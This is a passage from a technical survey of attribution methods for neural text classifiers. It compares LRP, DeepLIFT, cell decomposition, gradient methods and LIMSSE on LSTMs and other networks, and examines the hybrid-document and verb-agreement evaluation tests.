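Epsilon-LRP applies the chain rule for gradients with the ratio $f(z_j)/z_j$ in place of the slope $f'(z_j)$. Ancona and colleagues prove the result in this form. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. Under both methods, max pooling passes everything back to the position with the maximum value. On a convolutional text classifier with ReLU, epsilon-LRP therefore equals gradient × input, provided that $\epsilon$ is zero and the biases stay in the denominator. If LRP instead distributes the bias among the inputs, the two methods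 differ.

The equality does not hold for tanh. In the earlier example of a saturated tanh unit, the ratio is the average slope between zero and the unit's input, so LRP gives the two inputs the same scores as integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation.

The tanh curve passes through zero, so the ratio $f(z)/z$ never exceeds 1. Every gate in an LSTM is a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so inputs close to zero get very large coefficients. For an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores on image networks built from sigmoid units.

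### DeepLIFT measures from a baseline

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explain a difference instead of a total. They run the network on the real input and on a baseline input, and record every neuron's value in both runs. With a bar for the baseline values, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i - \bar a_i)\, w_{ij}}{z_j - \bar z_j}\, R_j ,$$

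and the relevance at the output starts at $s_k(X) - s_k(X')$. A bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so it absorbs nothing. The word scores add up to the difference between the two class scores, which is the same completeness property that integrated gradients have. With an all-zero baseline, no biases and activation functions that pass through zero, DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP give identical scores.

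Biases can greatly affect relevance scores. A ReLU unit with a bias of −10 outputs zero at an input of 9.99, so the input gets no relevance. At an input of 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the input's relevance under gradient × input and LRP jumps to 10.01, with −10 assigned to the bias. DeepLIFT assigns the input 0.01. It can also assign relevance where the slope is zero, because the output can still differ from its baseline value there.

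When a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the Rescale rule above still gives all the credit to that input. Shrikumar and colleagues add a second rule for such cases, which treats positive and negative differences separately. Neither rule covers neurons that are multiplied together.

### Four ways to share a product

Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, and the product has a relevance of 0.4 to share.

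| Rule | Gate | Signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Proportional | 0.154 | 0.246 | 0.4 |
| Equal split | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

All the rules except gradient × input conserve relevance. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed signal-take-all, the first extension of LRP to LSTMs that Poerner and colleagues later used. The proportional rule, from Ding and colleagues' work on machine translation in the same year, gives the gate $g/(g+s)$ of the relevance and the signal $s/(g+s)$. The equal split comes from Arjona-Medina and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning, which applied it to LSTMs they had modified.

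The proportional rule breaks down when the gate and the signal nearly cancel in the denominator, which can happen because a gate is always positive but a signal can be negative. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.49, the product is −0.245, and the rule gives the gate −12.25 and the signal about 12.0. These shares add up to the correct total, but each is far too large. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, had to raise the stabiliser from 0.001 to 0.2 to make this rule run reliably. They also tried a version with absolute values, which keeps both shares between zero and the total.

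### The case for giving gates nothing

The first argument for signal-take-all is that the gate's value already affects how much relevance the signal receives. If the gate had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the product would have been 0.08. A smaller product gets less relevance from the sum it feeds into, and the signal receives that smaller amount. On this view, a gate controls how much information passes but isn't itself information, which is also why the LSTM's designers included gates.

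*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds a more formal argument, based on a first-order expansion of the product around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where the signal is zero. At that point a small change in the gate has no effect, because the gate multiplies zero, so the expansion assigns relevance only to the signal. The expansion is exact if the signal comes from a ReLU but only approximate with tanh. In the example above, the first-order term for the signal is 0.55, not 0.4. The result also depends heavily on the choice of reference point. At the chosen point the signal is zero but the gate is unchanged, so comparing the product with that point can't show what moved the gate.

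Arras and colleagues trace relevance back along the LSTM's cell state and find that, under this rule, each word's deposit receives its own value multiplied by all the later forget gates. This equals the surviving deposit in cell decomposition. The methods differ only in how they handle the final tanh. LRP divides its output among the words in proportion to these deposits, while cell decomposition takes the words in reading order. In the earlier three-word example, LRP gives 0.298, −0.041 and 0.413, while cell decomposition gives 0.345, −0.045 and 0.369.

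For this derivation, the candidate values are assumed to depend only on the current word. In a real LSTM they also depend on the previous hidden state. LRP treats the candidate values as a signal, so they receive relevance, and the epsilon rule passes part of it back to the hidden state and on to earlier words, which cell decomposition can't do. If "used to be" changes the candidate values at "favorite" so that the amount added to the cell state there is negative, LRP can assign relevance to "used to be". Even in an LSTM that clears its memory at every step, LRP can trace the evidence back through the candidate values to the first word. Signal-take-all therefore follows the additive path and part of the multiplicative path, but not the part that runs through the gates.

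### What if the word works through the gate?

The gates' contribution may matter. Murdoch and colleagues built contextual decomposition on the idea that an LSTM makes words interact through its gates, and a word such as "not" or "but" contributes little except through these interactions. In the "fun but" example, where "but" acts only by closing the forget gate, signal-take-all gives "fun" 0.08 and "but" zero, as cell decomposition does.

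Giving gates a share of the relevance under LRP makes the result worse in this example. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the forget gate's product, with everything else unchanged.

| Rule for the forget gate | "fun" | "but" | Gate's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 0.071 | 0.018 | −0.009 |
| Equal split | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| DeepLIFT's 2016 product rule | 0.40 | −0.32 | none |

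Under the equal split, "but" becomes the strongest evidence for the class, even though it removed nine tenths of that evidence. The gate let 0.08 through, and the equal split assigns half of that to the gate as a positive contribution. Because "but" made the gate's input negative, it receives twice the gate's share, and the bias receives a negative share that offsets the excess. LRP can only distribute what passed through the gate, so it doesn't measure how much the gate blocked.

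The last row uses a rule from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 version of DeepLIFT. Let $\delta_g$ and $\delta_s$ be the changes in the gate and the signal from their baseline values. The rule credits them with

$$\delta_g\Big(\bar g_s + \tfrac12 \delta_s\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \delta_s\Big(\bar g + \tfrac12 \delta_g\Big),$$

where $\bar g_s$ is the signal's baseline value and $\bar g$ the gate's. With an all-zero baseline the forget gate sits at 0.9 and the memory is empty, so "but" accounts for a change of −0.8 in the gate and "fun" for a change of 0.8 in the memory. The scores of 0.40 and −0.32 nearly match those from integrated gradients, 0.39 and −0.31. This rule also shows when signal-take-all is right: if the text leaves a gate where the baseline had it, the gate's change is zero and the signal gets everything.

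The 2017 version of DeepLIFT doesn't carry this over as a solution for LSTMs. Arras and colleagues (2019) report that its designers regard the extension to recurrent networks as an open question. Poerner and colleagues combined DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with signal-take-all. Because signal-take-all gives gates no relevance, they lost the only benefit a baseline could have added there. The combination performed about as well as LRP.

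### The first test on an LSTM

Whether the objection matters for real text depends on how a trained LSTM handles such words. In 2017, Arras and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM that others had trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five classes, from very negative to very positive. It was weak, with 46.3% accuracy across the five classes and 82.9% at telling positive from negative. They compared LRP, using the signal-take-all rule, with the squared gradient norm.

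LRP's score for a negation depended on the word it negated, even though no gate received any relevance. For the class "very negative", LRP gave "not" and "n't" a positive score before words such as "worth", "funny" and "good", and a negative score before "waste" and "horrible". In the 2019 evaluation, the LSTM predicted "negative" for 213 two-word phrases in which a negation precedes a positive word. Across these phrases, the negation scored 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4.

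This LSTM must therefore handle much of negation through its candidate values, where LRP can trace it. This is easier because the network also processes text from right to left, so one half has already processed "good" when it reaches "not". The result greatly weakens the objection for this classifier, but it doesn't measure what went through the gates.

A low LRP score is hard to interpret, because a word that acts only through the gates would score near zero, as would a word the network did not use. For example, the LSTM labelled "it never fails to engage us" as very negative, and LRP gave "never" little relevance. Arras and colleagues infer that the network did not use the word. They are probably right, because the LSTM gave "fails to engage us" the same label, but the heatmap alone would not be enough to show this.

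The quantitative test zeroed up to five word embeddings in each of the 1,849 test sentences of ten words or more. In sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, the words with the highest scores for the true class were removed first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, the lowest-scored words were removed first, which should raise it. LRP had the larger effect in both cases. The gradient norm did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences because its lowest scores belong to words that hardly matter, rather than words that count against the true class. The version of LRP that conserves relevance exactly by sharing out the biases did slightly worse than the version that lets them absorb relevance.

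They also ranked all the words in the test set by their relevance to "very positive". LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall" and "screen", which may be due to chance or to something the network learned. Its bottom ten included "wrong", "n't" and "forgettable". The gradient norm ranked "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully" near the top.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because, as in Murdoch and Szlam's test, the only gradient score was unsigned. The word lists show only that the scores are plausible. The experiment does establish that LRP can be applied to an LSTM and produces signed scores that the network's behaviour confirms.

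It also did not compare rules for products. The 2019 evaluation compared them on the same LSTM by removing up to three words. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and occlusion by probability scores 100, signal-take-all scored 97 on the correctly classified sentences. The proportional rule scored 15, the absolute-value version −1 and the equal split −3. These last three rules also failed on an arithmetic task with a known answer.

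The rule that ignores gates performs much better than the rules that don't. I don't think this proves that gates carry no evidence.

 

When a gate receives relevance, the epsilon rule divides it among the gate's inputs, which often cancel. For example, inputs of 2.00 and −1.99 sum to 0.01, which leaves the gate near 0.5. If the gate has a relevance of 0.2, the inputs get about 40 and −40. A few such gates would outweigh everything else, which may be why these rules did no better than chance.

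### Why another study found LRP wanting

Ancona and colleagues had judged both methods much less favourably. They trained two classifiers on IMDB film reviews, a simple feed-forward network and an LSTM with 64 units, each with an accuracy of 87.3%. Their test, Sensitivity-n, removes random sets of $n$ words and checks whether the sum of the removed words' scores matches the change in the output. For each review and each $n$, they drew a hundred sets and computed the correlation between the two.

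On the feed-forward network, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every $n$, because the network was nearly linear. On the LSTM, LRP and DeepLIFT performed worse than the other methods. Ancona and colleagues advise against using their formulation of DeepLIFT on networks with multiplicative interactions.

They implemented both methods as modified gradients, replacing the slope of each activation function and leaving every other operation to ordinary backpropagation. In this formulation, each factor in a product receives the product's full relevance. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. With inputs of 3 and 2 and a baseline of zero, the output is 4, but this version of DeepLIFT gives each input 4, for a total of 8. Integrated gradients give 2.67 and 1.33. An LSTM contains such products at every step, and its sigmoid gates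 add the exploding ratios described above.

Arras and colleagues replied in both of their 2019 papers that this treatment violates conservation, so the LSTM results for LRP are not conclusive. The objection is fair, since Ancona and colleagues tested a method that nobody had proposed for LSTMs, and they acknowledge that LRP with an adjusted product rule had given interesting results in the 2017 experiment. But it doesn't show that signal-take-all would have done well on Sensitivity-n. Breaking conservation also doesn't necessarily make a method uninformative, since gradient × input breaks it on every LSTM and still beats chance in the deletion tests.

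Ancona and colleagues also objected that special product rules don't fit the modified chain rule and need custom code. But Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that one can get LRP scores from standard software by marking parts of the network as constants before taking gradient × input. Holding the gate constant gives signal-take-all, and holding half of the product constant gives the equal split. On a BERT model, this method ran almost twice as fast as a toolbox that computes the relevance explicitly.

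### Attention and newer recurrent networks

The same choice arises for a transformer's attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* shows that the usual version of LRP for transformers is signal-take-all, because it treats attention weights as constants and sends no relevance back through them. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the product's relevance equally and sends half back through the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the same division among current methods, and recent work uses both approaches.

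In transformers, the equal split can compete with constant attention. When Arras and colleagues tested whether the scores pointed to the subject of a verb, it did better than constant attention on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2, for reasons they could not identify. One difference from the LSTM case is that AttnLRP passes the attention weights' relevance through the softmax with gradient × input, which gives up conservation at that layer but avoids dividing by sums close to zero. Its developers justify giving up conservation by noting that a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a built-in bias. A sigmoid gate has the same property, so a similar rule might make the equal split work better on LSTMs.

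*MambaLRP* (2024) extends LRP to the state-space model Mamba. It identifies the layers where ordinary propagation breaks conservation and changes the rule there. Arras and colleagues suggest repeating their verb test on state-space models and on xLSTM, a 2024 extension of the LSTM.

LRP is still used on large models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) runs it as a modified gradient to study why language models fail on benchmarks, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while a model generates its answer. Practice varies more on LSTMs. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) derives shares for each layer inside the LSTM cell. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) skips the cell's internal steps and divides the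 relevance according to the absolute size of the input weights. This conserves the total relevance, but because the weights are fixed after training, two different inputs get the same shares.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), which deals with image classifiers, treats conservation as a constraint and each propagation rule as the choice of a reference flow. Conservation alone therefore doesn't determine which rule to use.

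*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes an LSTM for which the choice of propagation rule matters less. Its forget gate is always 1, its candidate values are always positive and depend only on the current word, and its other gates depend only on the previous hidden state. A word therefore enters the memory only as a signal, and no later word can erase it. The word "but" could no longer act by closing the forget gate, so signal-take-all would miss less. However, like input-cell attention, this approach requires replacing the classifier.

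## Is it decomposition for LSTMs and gradients for convolutional networks?

In January 2018, after comparing explanation methods on a GRU, an LSTM and a convolutional network, Poerner and colleagues recommended cell decomposition for LSTMs and gradient × input for convolutional networks. This pairing seems natural because Murdoch and Szlam designed decomposition for the LSTM's memory, and gradient × input is nearly exact on a shallow convolutional network. In the version they published in July, Poerner and colleagues instead recommended LRP and DeepLIFT for every network they had tested. They kept gradient × input as an alternative for convolutional networks and advised against decomposition. Decomposition and LRP were nearly level on LSTMs in both versions, so the advice did not change because decomposition had fallen behind.

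### Hybrid documents

Testing an explanation method requires some idea of where in a text the evidence is. Poerner and colleagues wanted to avoid human annotation, which is expensive and records what people notice rather than what the network used. So they split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them into hybrid documents of ten sentences each. Every word in a hybrid document keeps the label of the document it came from.

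The network classifies the hybrid document, and the explanation method scores each word for the predicted class $f(X)$. Let $t^*$ be the position of the highest-scored word, and $y(X,t^*)$ the label of the document that this word came from. Then

$$\mathrm{hit}(\phi, X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y(X,t^*) = f(X),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t \phi(t, f(X), X).$$

The share of hits is the method's pointing game accuracy, a measure from computer vision. For example, one network assigned a hybrid newsgroup post to the group on Middle East politics. The post contained a sentence about Armenians from that group, surrounded by remarks on religion and cars. One method got a hit because it gave its highest score to a word from the Middle East group. The gradient norm missed, giving its highest score to "denominational", which came from a different group.

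Every sentence in a hybrid document stays intact, so the network doesn't have to process the broken grammar that tests create when they delete words. But the document as a whole makes no sense.

Poerner and colleagues ran this test on 20 Newsgroups and on Yelp reviews from Pennsylvania, which they divided into negative (one or two stars) and positive (four or five). Their networks correctly classified 95 to 97% of ordinary Yelp reviews but only 71 to 74% of newsgroup posts. The researchers discarded hybrid documents that a network assigned to a class none of the sentences came from, because a hit was then impossible. This removed fewer than 0.1% of the Yelp hybrids but 14 to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids.

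### Verb agreement

A few keywords are usually enough to identify the topic of a post. Poerner and colleagues call this a small-context task and contrast it with large-context tasks, where the network must connect words that are far apart. Their large-context example is predicting whether the next verb will be singular or plural. After "the children in the green house said that the big telescope", the verb should be singular. If "who broke" replaces "said that", it should be plural. The words next to "children" and the words next to the verb are the same in both sentences, so the verb's number depends on the sentence as a whole.

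In this test, the network reads all the words before a verb and predicts the verb's number (singular or plural). When the prediction is correct, the explanation method gets a hit if it scores the subject highest. A looser count accepts any noun with the predicted number. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", "link" is a hit on both counts and "editor" only on the looser one. The looser count can also be used when the prediction is wrong, because a noun of the wrong number may have caused the error.

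The sentences came from Wikipedia, and a parser had marked their subjects, so Poerner and colleagues could test on about 1.4 million sentences without manual annotation. Their networks predicted 98.5 to 99.1% of the verbs correctly, which still left about 20,000 errors to explain. The task was slightly easier than it sounds because part-of-speech tags replaced all words outside the 10,000 most common, so a rare noun reached the network already marked as singular or plural.

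### LIMSSE

Poerner and colleagues also tested their own method, based on LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 to explain single predictions of any classifier. It fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), this model can be linear or a decision tree. In the version for text described in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), LIME picks a random set of distinct words, deletes every occurrence of them and runs the classifier on what remains. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and the model's coefficients are the relevance scores. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the default fit is a weighted ridge regression. This penalises large coefficients and gives more weight to copies that are close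 to the original text.

Deleting words at random destroys the word order that LSTMs and convolutional networks respond to. Poerner and colleagues therefore replaced the random deletions with short stretches of the original text, and called the result LIMSSE (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations). It draws 3,000 substrings of one to six consecutive words and runs the network on each of them alone. Let $Z_n$ be a substring, and let $\mathbf{z}_n$ be a vector with a 1 for every position that the substring covers and a 0 everywhere else. The relevance scores are the weights that best predict the class scores of the substrings:

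$$\hat{\mathbf{v}}_k = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v}} \sum_n \big(\mathbf{z}_n \cdot \mathbf{v} - s_k(Z_n)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose a network's score for "positive" is −0.5 on "not", 2 on "good" and −1.5 on "not good". If all three substrings occur equally often, the best-fitting linear model gives "not" a relevance of −1.5 and "good" a relevance of 1. The model is off by 1 on each substring because adding two word scores cannot reproduce the way "not" reverses "good". It still gives "not" a more negative score than the network gives the word alone, because the fit includes "not good".

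LIMSSE can also fit the probability instead of the class score. A third variant uses only the predicted label of each substring, so it also works for classifiers that output nothing else. This variant loses information about how strong the evidence was, and it did consistently worse.

Random sampling is a known weakness of LIME. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) says that LIME remains popular despite documented instability across repeated runs. LIMSSE also samples at random, but it could easily avoid this by running the network once on every substring. A 160-word text has only 945 substrings of one to six words, so this would take less than a third of the 3,000 runs.

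A more basic limitation is that LIMSSE never runs the network on the whole text. If an LSTM loses the information from a phrase before the end of a document, LIMSSE still scores the phrase by its effect in isolation.

### A lead of about one point

In the first version of Poerner and colleagues' paper, cell decomposition beat LRP on the LSTM in all three tests. The table gives the percentage of hits and an estimate of the sampling error.

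| Test (LSTM) | Decomposition | LRP | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup hybrids | 77.4 | 76.6 | 0.8 | about 1.1 |
| Yelp hybrids | 92.1 | 91.0 | 1.1 | about 0.45 |
| Verb agreement | 86.2 | 85.2 | 1.0 | about 0.04 |

These standard errors assume test sets as large as those in the published version, which had roughly 3,000 newsgroup hybrids, 7,550 Yelp hybrids and 1.4 million sentences. They also treat the two methods' hits as independent. But both methods explain the same predictions and will often hit or miss together, so the true standard errors are probably smaller.

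On the newsgroup hybrids, the lead is about 24 documents out of 3,000, which would be significant at the 5% level only if the methods disagreed on fewer than about 150 documents. The Yelp lead is about 2.4 standard errors and the agreement lead is more than 20, so neither is likely to be due to chance in the choice of test texts.

Other sources of error matter more when the lead is only one point. Each result comes from a single trained network, and retraining it from a different random start could change the ranking. Implementation details could change it too. The published version used a new implementation of LRP, and LRP's accuracy on the newsgroup LSTM rose from 76.6% to 79%, a gain more than twice decomposition's original lead. Decomposition's results on the LSTM are the same in both versions when rounded to whole percentages, which suggests that the gain came from the new implementation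 rather than a change in the network.

The first version therefore gave good evidence that decomposition works about as well as LRP on this LSTM, but not strong evidence for preferring decomposition.

### The published results

For the published version, Poerner and colleagues added DeepLIFT, two quasi-recurrent networks (one with GRU-like gates and one with LSTM-like gates), and a comparison with human judgement. The comparison uses 188 newsgroup posts about medicine or electronics. For each post, Mohseni and Ragan had published a list of words that people considered relevant. A method gets a hit if its highest-scored word is on the list. Posts that a network misclassified were removed, which left between 137 and 150 per network.

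The table gives the percentage of hits for the four methods most relevant to the original advice. Poerner and colleagues calculated gradient × input and LIMSSE for both the class score and the probability, and the table shows the class-score results. For verb agreement, it gives the strict count, which counts only the subject as a hit.

| Test | Network | Decomposition | LRP | Gradient × input | LIMSSE | Random word |
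|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp hybrids | GRU | 79 | 92 | 88 | 94 | 69 |
| | Quasi-GRU | 88 | 87 | 85 | 94 | 67 |
| | LSTM | 92 | 91 | 81 | 93 | 70 |
| | Quasi-LSTM | 88 | 84 | 77 | 93 | 69 |
| | Convolutional | – | 86 | 86 | 91 | 66 |
| Newsgroup hybrids | GRU | 75 | 82 | 79 | 85 | 20 |
| | Quasi-GRU | 79 | 83 | 76 | 87 | 19 |
| | LSTM | 77 | 79 | 59 | 83 | 22 |
| | Quasi-LSTM | 80 | 85 | 72 | 86 | 22 |
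| | Convolutional | – | 89 | 89 | 89 | 21 |
| Human word lists | GRU | 54 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 9 |
| | Quasi-GRU | 36 | 72 | 70 | 84 | 9 |
| | LSTM | 72 | 74 | 14 | 76 | 6 |
| | Quasi-LSTM | 51 | 81 | 47 | 84 | 6 |
| | Convolutional | – | 79 | 79 | 82 | 8 |
| Verb agreement | GRU | 84 | 90 | 81 | 62 | 27 |
| | Quasi-GRU | 87 | 90 | 62 | 62 | 27 |
| | LSTM | 86 | 86 | 73 | 67 | 27 |
| | Quasi-LSTM | 90 | 91 | 56 | 63 | 27 |

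LIMSSE was the best of these four methods, or tied for best, on every network in the hybrid and human tests. But on verb agreement its hit rate was only 62 to 67%. Always choosing the word directly before the verb would have scored 66 or 67%, because that word is the subject in two thirds of the sentences.

This collapse happens because the substrings are too short. In one test sentence, thirteen words, including "return", "religion" and "islands", separate the subject "information" from its verb. No substring of six words can contain both the subject and the end of the text. When the LSTM processes a substring that contains "religion", it predicts a verb for that fragment, so LIMSSE treats "religion" as evidence for a singular verb even though it isn't the verb's subject. Poerner and colleagues expected LIMSSE to be unsuitable for such tasks. Longer substrings might help, but they would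 make it harder for the linear model to separate the effects of individual words.

LIMSSE may also have had an advantage on hybrid documents, because it measures the effect of a short phrase on its own and the sentences in a hybrid document are unrelated. In a real review, a later sentence can change the significance of an earlier one, and LIMSSE would not capture that.

DeepLIFT stayed within four points of LRP in every comparison. Occlusion, which zeroes one word at a time, was much less consistent. On the LSTM, it matched LRP on verb agreement, with 86%, but found a word on the human list for only 19% of newsgroup posts. On the Yelp convolutional network, it scored 61%, below the 66% for a random word. This may be because occlusion underrates repeated evidence.

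Based on these results, Poerner and colleagues recommended LRP, DeepLIFT and LIMSSE for small-context tasks, and LRP and DeepLIFT for large-context ones.

### Why decomposition lost its recommendation

On the LSTM, decomposition and LRP differ by at most two points in all four tests. Decomposition is one point ahead on Yelp, LRP is two points ahead on the newsgroup hybrids and the human lists, and they tie on verb agreement. The two-point difference on the human lists is about three posts. In the looser agreement count, decomposition leads by 92% to 91% when the LSTM's prediction is correct and by 57% to 52% when it is wrong. That five-point lead is the largest difference between the two methods on the LSTM, and it favours decomposition, which Poerner and colleagues stopped recommending. With about 20,000 wrong predictions, the lead is far too large to be sampling error.

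The evidence against decomposition comes from the other networks. On the GRU, it trails LRP by 13 points on Yelp, 7 on newsgroups and 6 on verb agreement. On the human lists, it finds a relevant word in 54% of posts, against LRP's 85%, a gap too large to plausibly be chance even with fewer than 150 posts. Counting both agreement measures, LRP came within five points of the best method in 23 of 27 comparisons, while decomposition did so in only 13 of the 24 where it applied. Decomposition was therefore not the reliable method across architectures that Poerner and colleagues were looking for.

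For the quasi-recurrent networks, decomposition did almost as well as LRP on the newsgroup hybrids, with 79 and 80% against 83 and 85%, but much worse on the human lists, with 36 and 51% against 72 and 81%. According to Poerner and colleagues, this is probably because decomposition can credit the wrong word within these networks' five-word window. If the relevant word is "radio", for example, decomposition might choose a word two places later. In a hybrid document, that word usually belongs to the same sentence and still counts as a hit, but it is unlikely to be on the human list. The hybrid test can therefore show whether a method finds the right sentence, but not whether it picks the right word within it.

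Poerner and colleagues' other objection, a theoretical one, is that decomposition misses the multiplicative path. This objection applies to LSTMs too, although the test results don't show any harm there. It also applies in part to the LRP they recommend, since its signal-take-all rule gives gates no relevance.

For an ordinary LSTM classifier, then, these experiments give no accuracy-based reason to prefer LRP to cell decomposition. Poerner and colleagues did not include contextual decomposition, which also splits the gates, so their results are not evidence against it.

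### What became of the advice on gradients

Poerner and colleagues still call gradient × input a good alternative for convolutional networks, and "possibly" for GRUs. In the table, its results on the convolutional networks are identical to LRP's in all three tests, as one would expect because the two methods are nearly equivalent on a ReLU network. Recommending LRP for all networks therefore hardly changes the advice for convolutional ones.

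On the Yelp convolutional network, gradient methods did better than LRP when they explained the probability instead of the class score. Gradient × input scored 86% for the class score, the same as LRP, but 95% for the probability. Integrated gradients of the probability reached 96%, the highest result for that network. Poerner and colleagues think LRP and DeepLIFT did relatively poorly on some of the Yelp networks because both methods start from the class score. They planned to replace the two class scores with a single output, so that evidence for "positive" would automatically be evidence against "negative".

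On the newsgroup hybrids, gradient × input was right 89% of the time for the convolutional network and 59% for the LSTM. On the human lists, the figures were 79% and 14%. The LSTM classified newsgroup posts slightly better, with 73.0% accuracy against 70.5%, so its poor explanations don't reflect poor training.

But gradient methods can also do well on gated recurrent networks, as gradient × input did on the GRU, where it scored 79 to 88%. Integrated gradients also narrowed the gap on verb agreement, raising the result from 81 to 90% on the GRU, from 62 to 87% on the quasi-GRU and from 56 to 84% on the quasi-LSTM. The improvement on the ordinary LSTM was smaller, from 73 to 78%, which is still eight points below decomposition and LRP.

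### What counts as a hit

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) describes both tests as checking whether a method points to the known root cause of a prediction. "Known" is too strong, because a word's origin and grammatical role are known but its influence on the network is assumed. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a positive review can contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. They argue that these exceptions make the absolute figures unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods. That seems reasonable for gaps of 30 points but less convincing for gaps of one or two, since the exceptions may affect some methods more than others.

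The subject isn't always the right answer either. In "few if any events in history [are]", the subject is "events", but "few" is also a good clue that the verb will be plural. A method that correctly identifies "few" as the word the network relied on scores no hit on either measure, because "few" is not a noun.

Jumelet and colleagues' work on an LSTM language model suggests that the problem may be more widespread for singular verbs. The subject contributed most to plural verbs, but singular verbs also depended strongly on words without grammatical number. In simple sentences with a singular subject, the full model always favoured the correct verb, while the subject's part of the decomposition did so in only 73.3% of cases. With a plural subject, both figures were 100%. If the classifiers of Poerner and colleagues behave similarly, a faithful method could miss the subject in many singular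 sentences. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a different network and from contextual decomposition, which is itself an explanation method.

The labels in both tests also come from the data, not from the network. In principle, one could score well on hybrid documents without examining the network, by choosing the word most typical of the predicted class. A good parser could do the same on verb agreement. The methods in the study can't do this, because they have access only to the network. But the test doesn't show whether the network relied on the chosen word or on another one in the same sentence.

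Hybrid documents do have an advantage over human lists when a network relies on an odd clue. Poerner and colleagues show a hybrid post that the LSTM assigned to a newsgroup about the X Window System, a graphics system for computers. LRP and occlusion highlighted a postal address in Dortmund, which occurs only in posts from that group. Choosing the address counts as a hit in the hybrid test, but it would be a miss on the human list, like the surname "Kolstad" in the electronics post.

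The tests count only the highest-scored word, so a method could get that word right and still rank all the others badly, or give the wrong sign to every word that counted against the class. For one hybrid Yelp review, both LRP and LIMSSE got a hit, although LRP concentrated its relevance on fewer words and gave what Poerner and colleagues consider a cleaner explanation. The tests don't measure such differences, which matter to a user who wants a heatmap of a whole review.

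The Yelp results also look better than they are, because a random word is a hit about 70% of the time. With only two classes, most sentences in a hybrid review tend to come from the class that the network predicts. Gradient × input's 81% on the Yelp LSTM covers only 37% of the distance between a random choice and a perfect score. Its 59% on the newsgroup LSTM covers 47% of that distance, so the lower score is the better result. The gradient norm scored 67% on the same Yelp LSTM, slightly worse than a random choice.

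High baselines also complicate later uses of the test. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) built hybrid documents from human and ChatGPT sentences and averaged the results over three detectors. Random scores reached 56.5%. SHAP, which estimates each word's average contribution over different combinations of words, reached 69.2%, while LIME reached 54.6%, statistically no better than random. They used ordinary LIME, which masks words, so the result doesn't contradict LIMSSE's success. They consider the test's assumption reasonable for classifiers that are much more accurate than chance, but one of their detectors was only 74% accurate.

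*Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019) adapted the idea to a network that answers questions from a set of facts. Its test adds unrelated facts to the set and counts a hit if the highest-scored fact is one of the originals. The test uses only questions that the network still answers correctly, because the network is then more likely to have used the original facts.

In the verb agreement test, the subject stands directly before the verb in 66% of the LSTM's cases, so overall accuracy can obscure how well a method handles the difficult sentences. LRP and decomposition found the subject in 86% of all cases. Even if they got all the easy ones right, they found it in at least 59% of the rest, which is respectable but much less impressive than 86%.

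In their published summary, Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP and DeepLIFT for large-context tasks on all five architectures, but they did not train a convolutional network for verb agreement. For convolutional networks, they extrapolate from topic and sentiment classification. A convolutional network with a five-word window and max pooling might have trouble finding the subject of a long sentence, in which case there would be little correct reasoning to explain.

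## Which methods find an answer that is known in advance?

The hybrid-document and verb-agreement tests both assume that the network used particular words. If a method misses the subject of a verb, the method may be wrong, or the network may have relied on another word, such as "few" in "few if any events". To rule out the second possibility, researchers build or train networks in which only certain parts of the input can explain the output. No method passes all of these tests, and the ranking of methods changes with the task and the network.

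### Forcing a network to use the evidence

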